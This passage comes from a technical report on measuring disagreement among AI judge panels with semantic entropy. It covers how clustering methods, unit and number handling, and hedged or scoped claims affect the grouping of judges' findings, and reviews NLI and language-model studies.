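1. If the order is A, B, C, claim A opens a class and B joins it. The software compares C only with A, finds no match, and opens a second class. The result is {A, B} and {C}.
2. If the order is B, A, C, claim B opens a class and A joins it. C matches B, so it joins as well. The result is {A, B, C}.
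3. If the order is C, B, A, claim C opens a class and B joins it. A does not match C, so the result is {B, C} and {A}.

Of the six possible orders, the two that start with B give one class and the other four give two. With one output for each claim, the same claims and test results therefore give an entropy of either 0 or 0.92 bits, depending on the order.

Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge that their equivalence test is slightly "soft" and sometimes matches answers that are not quite equivalent. There may therefore be no unique set of classes, and the result might depend on the order in which answers are compared. When they inspected the outputs, the matches were usually clear, and they did not find a noticeable problem in practice. They leave improvements to later work.

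Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues later measured how often it happened by running the greedy method on answers to TriviaQA questions, normally with five answers per question. On average, 0.006 pairs per question shared a class without matching for one model, and 0.012 for another. Matching pairs that ended up in different classes were also rare, at 0.024 and 0.028 per question. The order in which answers are processed therefore hardly matters when the answers are short. Claims in technical reviews are longer and overlap in more ways, so intransitive matches are likely to be more common there.

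An evaluator can check for the problem by running the greedy method on many random orders and reporting the range of entropies. This takes almost no extra computation if the equivalence test has already compared every pair. When every output addresses an issue, three judges with ten outputs each give 435 pairs, which take 870 runs of an NLI model because each pair is tested in both directions.

### Other ways to form classes

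The alternatives to greedy grouping use the results for every pair of claims. These results form a graph in which each claim is a point and a line joins any two claims that match.

The simplest alternative is to put claims in the same class whenever a path of lines connects them. These classes are called the connected components of the graph. Claims A, B and C form one class, whatever their order. But one false match can merge two large classes, and a chain of small differences can connect claims that have little in common.

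The opposite approach requires every pair in a class to match. A and C must then be in different classes, and B can go with either. A false match does less harm here, but one missed match is enough to split a class.

Both methods can easily group outputs wrongly at real error rates. Suppose ten outputs belong to two true classes of five, and the test correctly classifies 87.1% of similar pairs and 96.8% of dissimilar ones, as GPT-5.4 did for Kim and colleagues. Connected components would merge the two classes if the test falsely matched any of the 25 pairs that have one output in each class. If errors are independent, the chance of that is 1 − 0.968²⁵, or 56%. Requiring every pair to match would keep a class of five whole only if the test correctly classified all ten of its pairs, which has a 0.871¹⁰, or 25%, chance of happening. Errors are probably not fully independent, since similar wording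 tends to cause similar mistakes, but neither method looks safe at these rates.

In the same example, an average of about 8.7 of the ten pairs inside each class would match, compared with 0.8 of the 25 pairs between classes. A method that considers how densely claims are connected could therefore recover the two classes despite the errors. Average linkage is one such method. It merges two groups when the average distance between their members is small enough. Abdaljalil and colleagues chose it for their embeddings because the equivalent of connected components can join unrelated groups, and the equivalent of requiring every pair to match is too sensitive to outliers. But their pseudocode takes outputs one at a time and adds each to the first group that is close enough, which would make the result depend on order again.

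Spectral clustering uses the pattern of matches in the whole graph. Liu applies it to the yes-or-no results of a prompted language model:

1. Write the results as a table E, with 1 for each pair that matches and 0 for each pair that does not.
2. Make a second table D with each claim's number of matches on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and compute L = D − E, known as the graph Laplacian.
3. Choose a number of classes, K, and compute K eigenvectors of L. These give every claim K coordinates, and claims in the same densely connected part of the graph get similar coordinates.
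4. Divide the claims into K groups according to their coordinates, using a standard method called k-means.

If two sets of claims have no matches between them, all the claims within a set get the same coordinates. Adding one false match moves the coordinates slightly but usually leaves the groups the same.

Liu proves that, under certain conditions, the entropy from this method approaches the entropy from perfect grouping as the number of texts grows. The test can make mistakes as long as it matches equivalent pairs sufficiently more often than non-equivalent ones. Liu then tried the method on sets of 30, 50 and 70 hobby sentences. For the four models whose rates of true and false matches differed by more than 40 percentage points, the average error in the entropy was 0.08 or less. For Ministral and Llama, the average error ranged from 0.13 to 0.49.

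Choosing K is difficult because the number of classes is part of what the evaluator wants to find out. Liu suggests cross-validation, which hides some of the results and checks which K predicts them best. Too small a K blurs the difference between true and false matches, and too large a K fits the noise. Cross-validation needs a reasonable number of outputs. Thirty outputs from three judges would equal the smallest set that Liu tested, but only if every output addressed the issue. With just A, B and C, spectral clustering can't determine whether B belongs with A or C. If K is 2, the coordinate that separates the claims is 1 for A, 0 for B and −1 for C (before scaling), so B is exactly halfway between the other two.

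| Method | Classes for A, B and C | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy grouping | One or two, depending on the order | Compares each output only with the first member of a class |
| Connected components | One | A single false match can merge two classes |
| Every pair must match | Two, with B in either | A single missed match can split a class |
| Spectral clustering | One or two, depending on K | Needs a value for K and enough outputs |

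For a small panel, a practical check is to run both connected components and the every-pair rule. The choice of method matters for an issue only if the two give different classes, and a person can then read the few claims that cause the difference.

### Vague and specific claims

All of these methods treat two claims as either the same or different, but one claim may be a vaguer version of another. Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues keep information about this relationship. In their example, a model asked whose coronation a march was written for gives answers that include "queen elizabeth ii" and "queen elizabeth". The first entails the second, but the second doesn't entail the first, so two-way entailment puts them in separate classes, as if they were as different as "george vi" and "edward viii".

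Their method tests every pair of answers for entailment in both directions and stores the results. It then looks for cycles, in which a series of entailments leads from one answer back to itself. When it finds a cycle, it merges two of the classes in it, keeps only the entailments that both shared, and searches again. When no cycles remain, it records any remaining entailments as relations between classes. In the example, "george vi" and "george VI" merge, while "queen elizabeth ii" remains a separate class that entails the class "queen elizabeth".

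The method then uses these relations to adjust the probabilities. It treats "queen elizabeth" as covering two possibilities, Elizabeth II and some other Queen Elizabeth, and divides its probability equally between them. It adds the half assigned to Elizabeth II to the probability of the more specific answer.

The same idea could apply to counts of judges' outputs. Suppose six outputs state that "the support at the clamped end is wrong" and four that "the program pins the clamped end". Treating the two claims as unrelated classes gives an entropy of 0.97 bits, and merging them gives 0 bits. Dividing the six vague claims equally assigns three to the pinned end and three to some other fault in the support, which gives shares of 0.7 and 0.3 and an entropy of 0.88 bits. The reduction is small because an equal division assumes that a judge making the vague claim was as likely to mean another fault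 as the pinned end. Here, asking the judges what is wrong with the support would be more informative than any formula.

The recorded relation is useful even if the evaluator doesn't use it to adjust the entropy. An engineer can see from it that one judge's finding is a more detailed version of another's, which calls for a different response than two conflicting findings would.

The full method also reserves some probability for answers that the model could have given but did not. This requires token probabilities, which are often unavailable for commercial models, and Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues tested the method only on short answers. It predicted wrong answers better than ordinary semantic entropy in significantly more than half of 40 comparisons, but those comparisons tested both changes together, so they do not show how much the relations contributed.

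The method does not fully solve the problem of order either. If claim A matches B and B matches C, but A does not match C, the classes depend on which pair the software merges first. If it merges A and B first, it drops the match between B and C and leaves C in a class of its own. If it merges B and C first, A is the one left out. On TriviaQA, the method reduced the number of non-matching pairs in the same class from 0.012 to 0.004 per question for one model and from 0.006 to 0.002 for the other. For the second model, the number of matching pairs in different classes rose slightly, from 0.024 to 0.030 per question.

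Two claims can agree on one point and conflict on another without either entailing the other. Liu notes that his measure does not account for this partial agreement. Splitting reviews into single claims beforehand removes many such cases.

### Grouping all judges' outputs together

The software should group all the judges' outputs together in one run. If it grouped each judge's outputs separately, two judges that consistently blamed different faults would each have one class and an entropy of zero. Those results would not show whether the judges agree, because "class 1" for one judge is unrelated to "class 1" for the other.

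Each judge's own entropy should also be calculated from these shared classes. Suppose claim B matches both A and C, but A and C do not match each other. Judge 1 makes claim A five times and claim C five times, while judge 2 makes claim B ten times. If each judge's outputs are grouped separately, judge 1 has two classes and an entropy of 1 bit, and judge 2 has one class and an entropy of 0, so the average is 0.5 bits. When the software pools all the outputs and uses connected components, B links A and C into one class, and the pooled entropy is 0. Subtracting the average from the pooled entropy would give a disagreement of −0.5 bits, but disagreement cannot be negative. With the shared classes, both judges have an entropy of 0, so the disagreement is also 0.

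Lin and Sie (2026), in *Quantifying the Reproducibility of Astrophysical Methods with Large Language Models*, faced the same issue when they studied how far a paper's text determines the method it describes. They used a then-unpublished paper on reconstructing the spectra of icy bodies beyond Neptune from a few brightness measurements. They gave language models only the title, then the title and abstract, and finally the methods section as well. At each stage, they sampled 200 descriptions of an algorithm that could do the reconstruction.

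Lin and Sie pooled the descriptions from all three stages and grouped them once, so that each stage became a different distribution over the same classes. They point out that if each stage were grouped separately, the classes would have no common basis for comparison. They compared amounts of text, not judges, but the reasoning applies equally to a panel of judges.

Lin and Sie grouped the descriptions in two ways. The first used a list of technical keywords to sort them into 15 classes. With these classes, the entropy for one model, a version of DeepSeek-R1, fell from 3.65 bits with the title alone to 3.03 with the abstract and 2.62 with the methods section. The second used embeddings from a model designed for code. Lin and Sie caution that the embedding entropies depend on the settings of the clustering software, so they rely mainly on the changes between stages. An evaluator comparing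 two panels would likewise need to use the same test, cutoff and grouping method for both.

Their embedding method also sets aside outliers as noise, which helps filter out nonsensical algorithms. In a panel of judges, an outlier could be the only output that mentions a serious fault, so it should keep its own class.

Software that uses greedy grouping should first shuffle all the judges' outputs together. Otherwise the first judge's outputs start most of the classes, and the software compares the other judges' outputs mainly with the first judge's wording.

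## Errors with numbers, units and precision

Equivalence tests can group together technical claims that differ in meaning because of a single digit or unit, and can separate claims that mean the same thing but have no digits in common. The table lists seven kinds of difference, each with a pair of expressions that belongs in one meaning class and a pair that doesn't.

| Kind of difference | Same meaning | Different meaning |
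|---|---|---|
| Digits and words | 20 elements; twenty elements | 12 elements; twenty elements |
| Date formats | 3 May 2026; 2026-05-03 | 3 May 2026; 2026-05-04 |
| Units | 2 bar; 0.2 MPa | 2 bar; 2 MPa |
| Rounding | 0.667 mm; 0.67 mm, for most purposes | 0.667 mm; 0.67 mm, for a part that must fit to a thousandth of a millimetre |
| Bounds | at most 5 kN; no more than 5 kN | at most 5 kN; 5 kN |
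| Percentages | 8%; 0.08 | up 2%; up 2 percentage points |
| Orders of magnitude | 0.0015 m; 1.5 × 10⁻³ m | 1.5 × 10⁻³ m; 1.5 × 10⁻² m |

A bound gives less information than an exact value. "The load is 5 kN" entails "the load is at most 5 kN", but the reverse does not hold, so two-way entailment should put the two claims in different meaning classes. Percentage changes can confuse both people and software. An error rate that rises from 10% to 12% has risen by 2 percentage points, or by 20%. A judge that writes "up 2%" probably means the rise to 12%, but it could also mean a rise to 10.2%.

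### What a unit does to the entropy

Suppose four judges review a program that simulates a hydraulic valve, and each produces four outputs stating what the supply pressure should be. Two judges always write 2 bar and the other two always write 0.2 MPa. These pressures are equal, so the pooled entropy of the 16 outputs should be 0. An equivalence test that does not convert units puts eight outputs in each of two classes, which raises the pooled entropy to 1 bit. Each judge uses only one unit, so its own entropy stays at 0 and the whole bit looks like disagreement between judges, which an engineer would then waste time investigating.

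Merging outputs that differ in meaning is more dangerous than separating outputs that mean the same thing, because it hides disagreement and gives nobody a reason to check. If two judges write 2 bar and two write 2 MPa, their pressures differ by a factor of ten and the pooled entropy should be 1 bit. A test that ignores the unit merges all 16 outputs and gives an entropy of 0.

The table adds three variations. Disagreement here is the pooled entropy minus the average of the judges' own entropies.

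| What the judges write | Correct pooled entropy | Error in the test | Measured pooled entropy | Measured disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two write 2 bar, two write 0.2 MPa | 0 bits | Does not convert | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Three write 2 bar, one writes 0.2 MPa | 0 bits | Does not convert | 0.81 bits | 0.81 bits |
| Each writes 2 bar twice and 0.2 MPa twice | 0 bits | Does not convert | 1 bit | 0 bits |
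| Two write 2 bar, two write 2 MPa | 1 bit | Ignores the unit | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Two write 2 bar, one writes 0.2 MPa, one writes 2 MPa | 0.81 bits | Ignores the unit | 0.81 bits | 0.81 bits |

When every judge switches between units, the missed conversion makes the judges look uncertain instead of opposed. The error in the last row is the hardest to catch, because the entropy is correct even though the classes are wrong. The judge that wrote 2 MPa disagrees with the other three, but a test that compares only the numbers groups it with the judges that wrote 2 bar and puts the one that wrote 0.2 MPa in a separate class.

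### NLI models and numbers

Early NLI models were very poor at this. Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018), in *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, found that a standard collection of sentence pairs contained few quantities, so they built their own test from algebra problems. They started with about 2,500 sentences and altered the numbers by rule. To make an entailed pair, they changed a number and added "more than" or "less than" so that the new sentence was still true. For example, if Tim has 350 pounds of cement, he has less than 750 pounds. To make a contradiction, they either changed only the number or put "more than" or "less than" before the original number. To make a neutral pair, they swapped the two sentences of an entailed pair.

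The test contained 7,596 numerical pairs. Six models labelled between 21.2% and 31.3% of them correctly, below the 33% expected from guessing among the three labels. The same models scored between 63.5% and 74.2% on ordinary pairs. Human annotators considered 98 of 100 sampled numerical pairs trivial. One of the errors that prompted the test shows how a false merge happens. A model decided that a $200,000 grant to legal services in Ohio entailed a $900,000 grant to legal services in Missouri, presumably because the sentences shared so many words.

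Ravichander, Naik and colleagues (2019), in *EQUATE*, combined that test with four others:

- 166 pairs from earlier entailment collections
- 968 pairs from news stories
- 250 pairs of economics headlines from Reddit
- 722 pairs from arithmetic problems

Ravichander and colleagues found that nine published NLI models did no better on average than a program that always chose the most common label. They also cite a 2008 study in which numerical discrepancies caused 29% of the contradictions collected from Wikipedia and Google News, so the models' weakness with numbers affects a large share of real conflicts.

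They then built a program called Q-REAS, which extracts the quantities from both sentences and applies arithmetic and rules to them. Compared with the best NLI model, it scored 24.2% higher on the numerical tests and 8.1% lower on the verbal ones. The paper uses percent signs for these differences, but they are presumably percentage points. A parser therefore works better alongside a language test than in place of it.

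Numbers remained an easy way to fool the next generation of NLI models. *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (Williams, Thrush and Kiela, 2020) analysed sentence pairs that people had written over three rounds to trick such models. The correct label depended on a number, date, age or count in 40.8% of the first round's pairs, 38.5% of the second's and 20.3% of the third's. Developers trained the later models on pairs from earlier rounds, so the fall may mean the models had improved. But the third round also used texts from outside Wikipedia, which may have contained fewer numbers.

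The problem still affects semantic entropy. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues, 2026) grouped answers with an NLI model, as the founding studies did. The researchers report that these models frequently put "20" and "twenty" in different classes and often merge different but nearby dates, such as "20th December 1988" and "19/12/1988". They give no rates for either error. To fix both, they rewrite number words as digits and put dates in year-month-day order before grouping.

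Rewriting dates would not have helped with the 1998 example from Farquhar and colleagues, because a full date and a year alone differ in meaning. A better NLI model would also separate them.

### Current language models and embeddings

Zhang (2026), in *Symbolic Augmentation Closes a Canonical-Equivalence Blind Spot in Neural Fact-Checkers*, provides the most direct evidence on unit conversion. Zhang assembled 1,500 pairs, each with a sentence from a scientific paper and a restatement that was either correct or contained a particular type of error. An NLI model called ModernBERT did well after training on these pairs. Zhang then converted the quantities in correct restatements to other units, changing 95 °C to 368.15 K, for example, or 0.5 mol/L to 500 mmol/L. The model accepted only 66 of the 181 converted versions, or 36.5%. It labelled 99 of the other 115 as wrong by at least a factor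 of ten.

DeepSeek V4-Flash, a much larger language model, did far better, accepting 83.4% of correct conversions, but it still rejected about one in six. In a panel, such errors would probably not average out. If eight outputs give 2 bar and eight give 0.2 MPa, the test makes almost the same comparison each time, so a wrong answer is likely to recur.

Other changes of notation caused fewer errors. ModernBERT accepted 96.7% of restatements that spelled out a unit's name, such as "kelvin" for K, and 68% of those that switched between decimal and scientific notation, though these tests had only 30 and 25 items.

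More training examples largely fixed the conversion errors. When Zhang added about 155 converted restatements to the 1,200 training pairs, ModernBERT's acceptance rate rose to 98.2%. The same code generated the conversions for training and testing, so the result shows that the model can learn particular conversions, but not how it would handle a unit it had never seen.

Large language models seem better at noticing a wrong unit than at recognising a correct conversion. Zhang scored them by F1, which combines the share of errors a model catches with the share of its flagged errors that are real, and equals 1 when both are perfect. For wrong units, DeepSeek V4-Flash scored 0.958, GPT-5.5 0.975 and Claude Opus 4.7 1.000. Claude's score is somewhat inflated, because language models also supplied the reference labels, and Claude Opus 4.7 settled the 140 cases in which two other models disagreed.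 Even so, these results suggest that a strong model used as the equivalence test would produce more false splits than false merges when units vary.

In the same study, every ready-made neural fact-checker scored zero at identifying quantities that were wrong by a factor of ten or more. But those programs report only whether the evidence supports a claim, and the rule Zhang used to translate their answers into error types could never choose "wrong scale". They would therefore have scored zero whether or not they rejected the faulty claims.

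*Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible reason why conversions are hard. Seven open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters answered questions such as "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?" They were usually right when the quantities were far apart, but their accuracy fell sharply as the quantities got closer.

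The researchers then tried to predict the preferences of one model, Qwen3-4B-Base, for pairs of lengths within a factor of about 1.6 of each other. Which number was larger and which unit was larger together explained 76% of the variation, while the true difference in length explained 2%. The model seemed to weigh the larger number against the larger unit instead of converting both lengths to a common unit.

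Equal quantities in different units are the extreme case, because the larger number always comes with the smaller unit. In "2 bar" and "0.2 MPa", the difference in the numbers exactly offsets the difference in the units. The study is only suggestive evidence about a panel of AI judges, because it asked which quantity was larger and tested fairly small models. *Exposing Numeracy Gaps* (2025) reports that a larger model, GPT-4o, also got some simple number comparisons wrong, though GPT-4o is now old.

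Embeddings are the weakest option for numbers. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 embedding models on 1,000 financial questions, each with two possible answers that differed only in a number. For "Who owns over 15% of the company?", one answer gave a 20% stake and the other a 5% stake. Across the models and 18 ways of writing the numbers, the correct answer's embedding was closer to the question's 54% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Accuracy averaged 62% for numbers such as 0.8 but 50% for four-digit integers.

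In another experiment, Deng and colleagues embedded 1,000 versions of a sentence about a shareholding, changing only the size of the holding from 1 to 1,000. Sentences with neighbouring numbers had cosine similarities close to 1, so the cutoff of 0.95 that Abdaljalil and colleagues used for grouping would probably put many of them in the same group. The surrounding words seem to contribute to this, because the similarities were lower when the researchers embedded the numbers alone.

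### Parsing the quantities first

A repair is to handle the quantities by rule and use the language test only for the wording:

1. Find each quantity in a claim and record what it measures, its value, its unit, its comparator (such as "equal to" or "at most") and the tolerance that applies.
2. Rewrite number words as digits and dates in one format, and convert every value to a common unit.
3. Compare the quantities. They match if they measure the same thing, have the same comparator, and have values within the tolerance.
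4. Replace the numbers and units in both claims with a placeholder, and run the usual equivalence test on what remains. The claims belong together only if both the quantities and the wording match.
5. If the software cannot parse one of the claims, leave the whole pair to the language test or to a person.

For the hydraulic valve, the first steps would give these results:

| Claim | Comparator | Value and unit | Value in pascals |
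|---|---|---|---|
| The supply pressure should be 2 bar | equal to | 2 bar | 200,000 |
| The supply pressure should be 0.2 MPa | equal to | 0.2 MPa | 200,000 |
| The supply pressure should be 2 MPa | equal to | 2 MPa | 2,000,000 |
| The supply pressure should be at most 2 bar | at most | 2 bar | 200,000 |

The first two claims match. The third has a different value and the fourth a different comparator.

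Software can also treat a bound or range as an interval. "5 kN" is a single point, "at most 5 kN" covers everything up to 5, and "between 4 and 6 kN" covers the values from 4 to 6. One quantity entails another if its interval lies inside the other's, so two quantities entail each other only if their intervals are the same. Q-REAS uses this kind of containment check for ranges.

Free software can do much of this work. Zhang's rule-based verifier uses quantulum to find quantities in text and Pint to convert them. It first checks whether two quantities have the same physical dimension, so a pressure can never match a length. It then treats values as equivalent if they are within 1% of each other after conversion. It also looks for values that differ by a factor of ten or more, but that check alone would be too loose for grouping claims because it would not separate 24 hours from 48 hours.

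A language model can also decide for itself when to use a calculator. *CoSineVerifier* (Feng, An and colleagues, 2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to compare scientific answers with a reference, using a Python interpreter and a unit converter when needed. The table compares it with a version of the same size that judges without tools, and with OpenAI's o3, a much more general model.

| Model | VerifyBench-Hard | SCI-Bench |
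|---|---|---|
| CoSineVerifier, 4 billion parameters, with tools | 91.9% | 89.7% |
| CoSineVerifier, 4 billion parameters, without tools | 85.4% | 85.9% |
| o3 | 88.7% | 87.5% |

The tools probably account for some of the improvement, but the two small models also differ in their training. A model given a calculator may still misuse it. After the first stage of training, only 76% of the verdicts that relied on a tool were correct, and further training raised this to 90%.

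### Where parsing fails

Zhang's rule-based verifier accepted only 48.1% of the correct conversions, well below DeepSeek's 83.4%. The errors more likely came mainly from finding or pairing the quantities in the text than from arithmetic, since Zhang derived the conversions from the verifier's own unit rules. Zhang had made pairing easier by using only source sentences with three quantities or fewer.

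Claims in reviews often contain more than one number. "The density should be 7,850, not 7.85" gives a correct value and a faulty one, and a parser that doesn't record which is which could match it with the reverse claim. Some claims compare quantities without giving their values. "The time step is twice the stability limit" agrees with "the time step is 2 ms" if the limit is 1 ms, but the software can't match them without knowing the limit. Ravichander and colleagues mention similar trouble with words such as "dozen" and "teenagers", which imply quantities without stating them.

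Judges also leave units out, especially when they copy values from code. Steel has a density of about 7,850 kg/m³, but a finite element program that works in tonnes and millimetres would store it as 7.85 × 10⁻⁹. A parser without access to the program's unit system cannot tell that these values are the same. *AutoVerifier* (2026) accepts "6.79" as equivalent to "6.79 Nm" if the question asks for a torque in newton metres. It gives no verdict if the question does not specify the unit or the answer contains several possible final numbers. A panel could apply the same rule by stating the units in the instructions to every judge.

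Even when the unit is present, a conversion may depend on context or on further facts:

- A temperature of 10 °C is 283.15 K, but a temperature rise of 10 °C is a rise of 10 K.
- A pressure of 2 bar on a gauge that reads zero in open air is about 3 bar in absolute terms.
- A concentration of 12 nM cannot be converted to milligrams per millilitre without the substance's molar mass, as Zhang points out.
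- A torque of 5 newton metres and an energy of 5 joules have the same physical dimension but are different quantities.
- The date 03/04/2026 is in March in the United States and in April in Britain.

Some judges might give a formula where others give a number. *SCI-Verifier* (2025) instructs the model to check step by step whether two expressions are algebraically equivalent and, if it is still uncertain, to evaluate both at several points. Matching values at a few points are good evidence that the expressions are equivalent, but they don't prove it.

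The evaluator should record how many claims the software could not parse. They can then calculate the entropy twice, first with each of those claims in the class it most resembles and then with each in a class of its own. If the results are close, the parsing failures have little effect on the entropy.

### Choosing a tolerance

Exact equality is too strict for converted values, because judges round. A judge that converts 2 bar to pounds per square inch will probably write 29 psi, which converts back to 1.99948 bar. With a tolerance of 1%, this matches 2 bar. *SciIF* (2026), a test of how well models follow instructions on scientific problems, compares numbers to four significant figures unless the reference answer gives a tolerance. To four figures the two pressures are 1.999 and 2.000, so this rule would treat them as different.

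But any tolerance can break transitivity. With a tolerance of 0.5 kN, a load of 5.0 kN matches 5.4 and 5.4 matches 5.8, but 5.0 does not match 5.8. Suppose four judges each estimate in four outputs the load at which a bracket fails. The first always says 5.0 kN, the second and third 5.4, and the fourth 5.8. The result of greedy grouping then depends on which output comes first:

| First output | Classes | Pooled entropy | Judge that seems to disagree |
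|---|---|---|---|
| 5.4 kN | 5.0, 5.4 and 5.8 together | 0 bits | None |
| 5.0 kN | 5.0 with 5.4; 5.8 alone | 0.81 bits | Fourth |
| 5.8 kN | 5.4 with 5.8; 5.0 alone | 0.81 bits | First |

If the software shuffles the outputs, it has a 50% chance of reporting complete agreement and a 25% chance of singling out each of the two outer judges.

Fixed intervals avoid this problem because every value falls in exactly one of them. Rounding to the nearest kilonewton puts 5.0 and 5.4 in one class and 5.8 in another, whatever the order. But nearly equal values on either side of a boundary go into different classes. For example, 5.49 rounds to 5 and 5.51 rounds to 6. The boundaries are also arbitrary. With intervals from 5 to 6 and from 6 to 7, all three estimates fall in the same class and the entropy is 0.

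A boundary with a practical meaning is better. If the bracket has to carry 5.5 kN, the estimates of 5.0 and 5.4 mean it would fail, and 5.8 means it would hold. The split between the fourth judge and the others then matters to the design, even though 5.4 is as close to 5.8 as to 5.0.

Dates with different levels of detail cause the same problem as tolerances. If "1998" matches any date in that year, it matches both "1 October 1998" and "3 March 1998", which do not match each other. When Lamb and colleagues grade answers as right or wrong, they compare the month and day only if the reference answer includes them. A panel has no reference answer, so the evaluator has to take the level of detail from the question. If the question asks for a year, the software can reduce every date to its year before grouping.

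Even when the classes are correct, entropy does not measure how far apart the values are. If two judges answer 2 bar and two answer 2.2 bar, and the tolerance separates these values, the entropy is 1 bit. It is also 1 bit if the second pair answers 200 bar. An engineer therefore needs to see the values in each class as well as the entropy.

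## Errors with scope, conditions and hedges

Two findings can agree on every number and unit and still make different claims. "The valve fails above 80 °C" is a reason to replace a valve, while "the valve can fail above 80 °C" may only be a reason to test it. These claims differ in strength, which is whether they say something may, does or must happen. Claims can also differ in scope, which is the cases, population, time, operating range and conditions they cover. They differ in type when, for example, one states an association ("failures are more common above 80 °C") and another states a cause ("heat above 80 °C makes the valve fail").

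### One finding in four versions

Suppose four judges review the test records for one model of valve, and each always writes the same one of these claims:

- A: "The valve fails."
- B: "The valve fails above 80 °C."
- C: "The tested valves failed above 80 °C."
- D: "The valve can fail above 80 °C."

The table compares B with the other three, taking A to mean that the valve fails at any temperature.

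| Pair | What differs | Entailment | Why it does not run the other way |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Condition | A entails B | The valve might work at 60 °C |
| B and C | Population | B entails C, if the tests went above 80 °C | Valves outside the test might survive |
| B and D | Strength | B entails D | A valve that can fail does not always fail |

Entailment also holds in only one direction for the other three pairs. A entails C and D because it entails B, which entails both, and C entails D because a valve that has failed can fail. A strict test, which requires entailment in both directions, therefore merges none of the six pairs and gives a pooled entropy of 2 bits, all of it between judges. A loose test, which accepts entailment in either direction, merges all six and gives an entropy of 0.

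The wording does not always settle which statement entails the other. Suppose one judge writes "the valve fails" (A) and another writes "the valve fails above 80 °C" (B). If the first judge meant that the valve fails in some conditions, B entails A. But if the second judge meant that it fails only above 80 °C, B contradicts the literal reading of A, which implies that the valve also fails at 60 °C.

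Claims about causes and quantities raise similar problems. "Heat caused the valves to fail" normally entails that heat was associated with failure, but the association does not entail the causal claim, since the hotter tests might also have used higher pressure. "All the tested valves failed" entails "some of the tested valves failed", but many readers take "some" to mean "not all", which would make the two claims conflict.

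### Which error costs more

A strict test counts a more cautious statement of the same finding as disagreement. A loose test avoids this by grouping limited claims with general ones, but then judges who disagree about whether a fault affects five valves or every valve the company has sold appear to agree.

When people use entropy to decide what to check, a single false merge does more damage than a single false split, which only adds a few minutes of reading for an engineer.

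Large numbers of false splits also hide real disagreements. Suppose a review covers 100 issues, and the judges have a meaningful disagreement about scope on ten of them. A strict test flags those ten and 50 others where only the hedging differs. An engineer with time to check 20 issues, chosen at random from the 60, would find 3.3 of the ten on average. If a loose test flagged nothing, the engineer would have to choose 20 from all 100 and would find two on average. The strict test is the better starting point, but it needs a way to set aside issues where only the hedging differs.

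Hedging habits also vary by subject. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) reports that hedges are nearly universal in most fields but less common in two journals, one on electronics and one on fractals. If judges adopt the wording of the work they review, measured disagreement under a strict test could be higher in one field than in another just because hedging differs.

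### Quantifiers and negation in NLI models

Older NLI models often got simple logical wording wrong. *LoNLI* (Tarunesh, Aditya and Choudhury, 2021) contains 363 sentence templates covering 17 kinds of reasoning, each filled in 1,000 ways. DeBERTa-large, the kind of model that Kuhn and colleagues later used for grouping, labelled 91% of ordinary pairs correctly but only 69.9% of the LoNLI pairs. Quantifiers were among the harder categories.

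Some failures were on very simple sentences. Every model missed the contradiction between "Sue but not Harry is a dentist" and "Harry is a dentist". The models also tended to answer "contradiction" when a sentence contained "not", even if the correct label was entailment. They switched unpredictably between the logical reading of "some" (at least one, possibly all) and the everyday reading (some but not all).

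*Generalized Quantifiers as a Source of Error in Multilingual NLU Benchmarks* (Cui, Hershcovich and Søgaard, 2022) presents a test of 300 premise-hypothesis pairs built around quantifiers such as "most", "less than half" and "between 80% and 90%". The best model tested labelled 48% correctly, compared with 33% for guessing. One model correctly labelled a contradiction about the share of children wearing red tops, but mislabelled it when the researchers changed the colours to beige and cyan. The test exaggerates the problem, because the researchers selected pairs that were difficult for an NLI model. On ordinary English test sets, the two models they examined were only one or two percentage points less accurate when a quantifier was present.

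Negation can also cause errors when it has no bearing on the answer. Naik and colleagues added "and false is not true" to the second sentence of each pair, which leaves the correct label unchanged. The accuracy of six models fell from 64–74% to 40–52%. Adding "and true is true" lowered it to 47–58%, so the extra words account for much of the drop and "not" for the rest. When the researchers replaced a word with its opposite, such as "love" with "hate", the models correctly labelled at most 36% of the resulting contradictions. That kind of error could put "the valve opens too early" and "the valve opens too late" in the same meaning class.

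GPT-3 and related early large language models were also often insensitive to negation in a 2023 study by Truong and colleagues, summarised in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026). Larger models did no better or did worse, and only training to follow instructions reduced the problem.

### More recent language models

In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI judges notice missing conditions and hedges. They built 2,092 pairs of answers to questions in medicine, law, science and other subjects, and planted an error in one answer of each pair. In 523 pairs, the faulty answer lacked an essential condition, such as the group of patients to whom a treatment applies. In another 523, it stated a qualified claim as an absolute one. Seven judges then had to choose the better answer, and most scored above 90%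 on most of the study's measures.

In a harder set of 139 pairs, the seven judges often chose the worse answer when it left out a condition. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose correctly in 76.3% of all the pairs, the best overall score, but in only 36.7% of the 30 with a missing condition. The judges' scores on those 30 ranged from 33.3% to 56.7%, where guessing would give 50%. These scores are partly due to how the researchers made the set. They gave the better answer a small flaw and the worse one some extra correct details, so a judge could have noticed the missing condition and still preferred the worse answer. With only 30 pairs, each score is also uncertain by about 15 percentage points.

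In a part of the study that is closer to matching review claims, Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the judges' written explanations and decided whether each one identified the planted error. A person checked 120 of these decisions and agreed with 110. The person could see Claude's decisions, which may have raised the agreement. In the other ten, Claude had rejected an explanation that the person accepted, and six of those concerned a missing condition. A language model used as an equivalence test might therefore produce false splits when judges describe the same omission in different ways.

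*Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of legal question answering in Korean, found that an AI judge agreed with people on 88.3% of answers. The judge often accepted generic answers that left out a necessary detail, such as the Ministry of National Defense, and tended to penalise answers that were more specific than the official reference.

A model might accept an incomplete claim because it fills in the missing part itself. *LogicGraph* (2026) gives an example in which a solution reached its conclusion without citing the rule that linked it to the facts. A formal verifier rejected the step, but the AI judges accepted it. A model comparing "the valve fails" with "the valve fails above 80 °C" might likewise fill in the temperature from the rest of the review.

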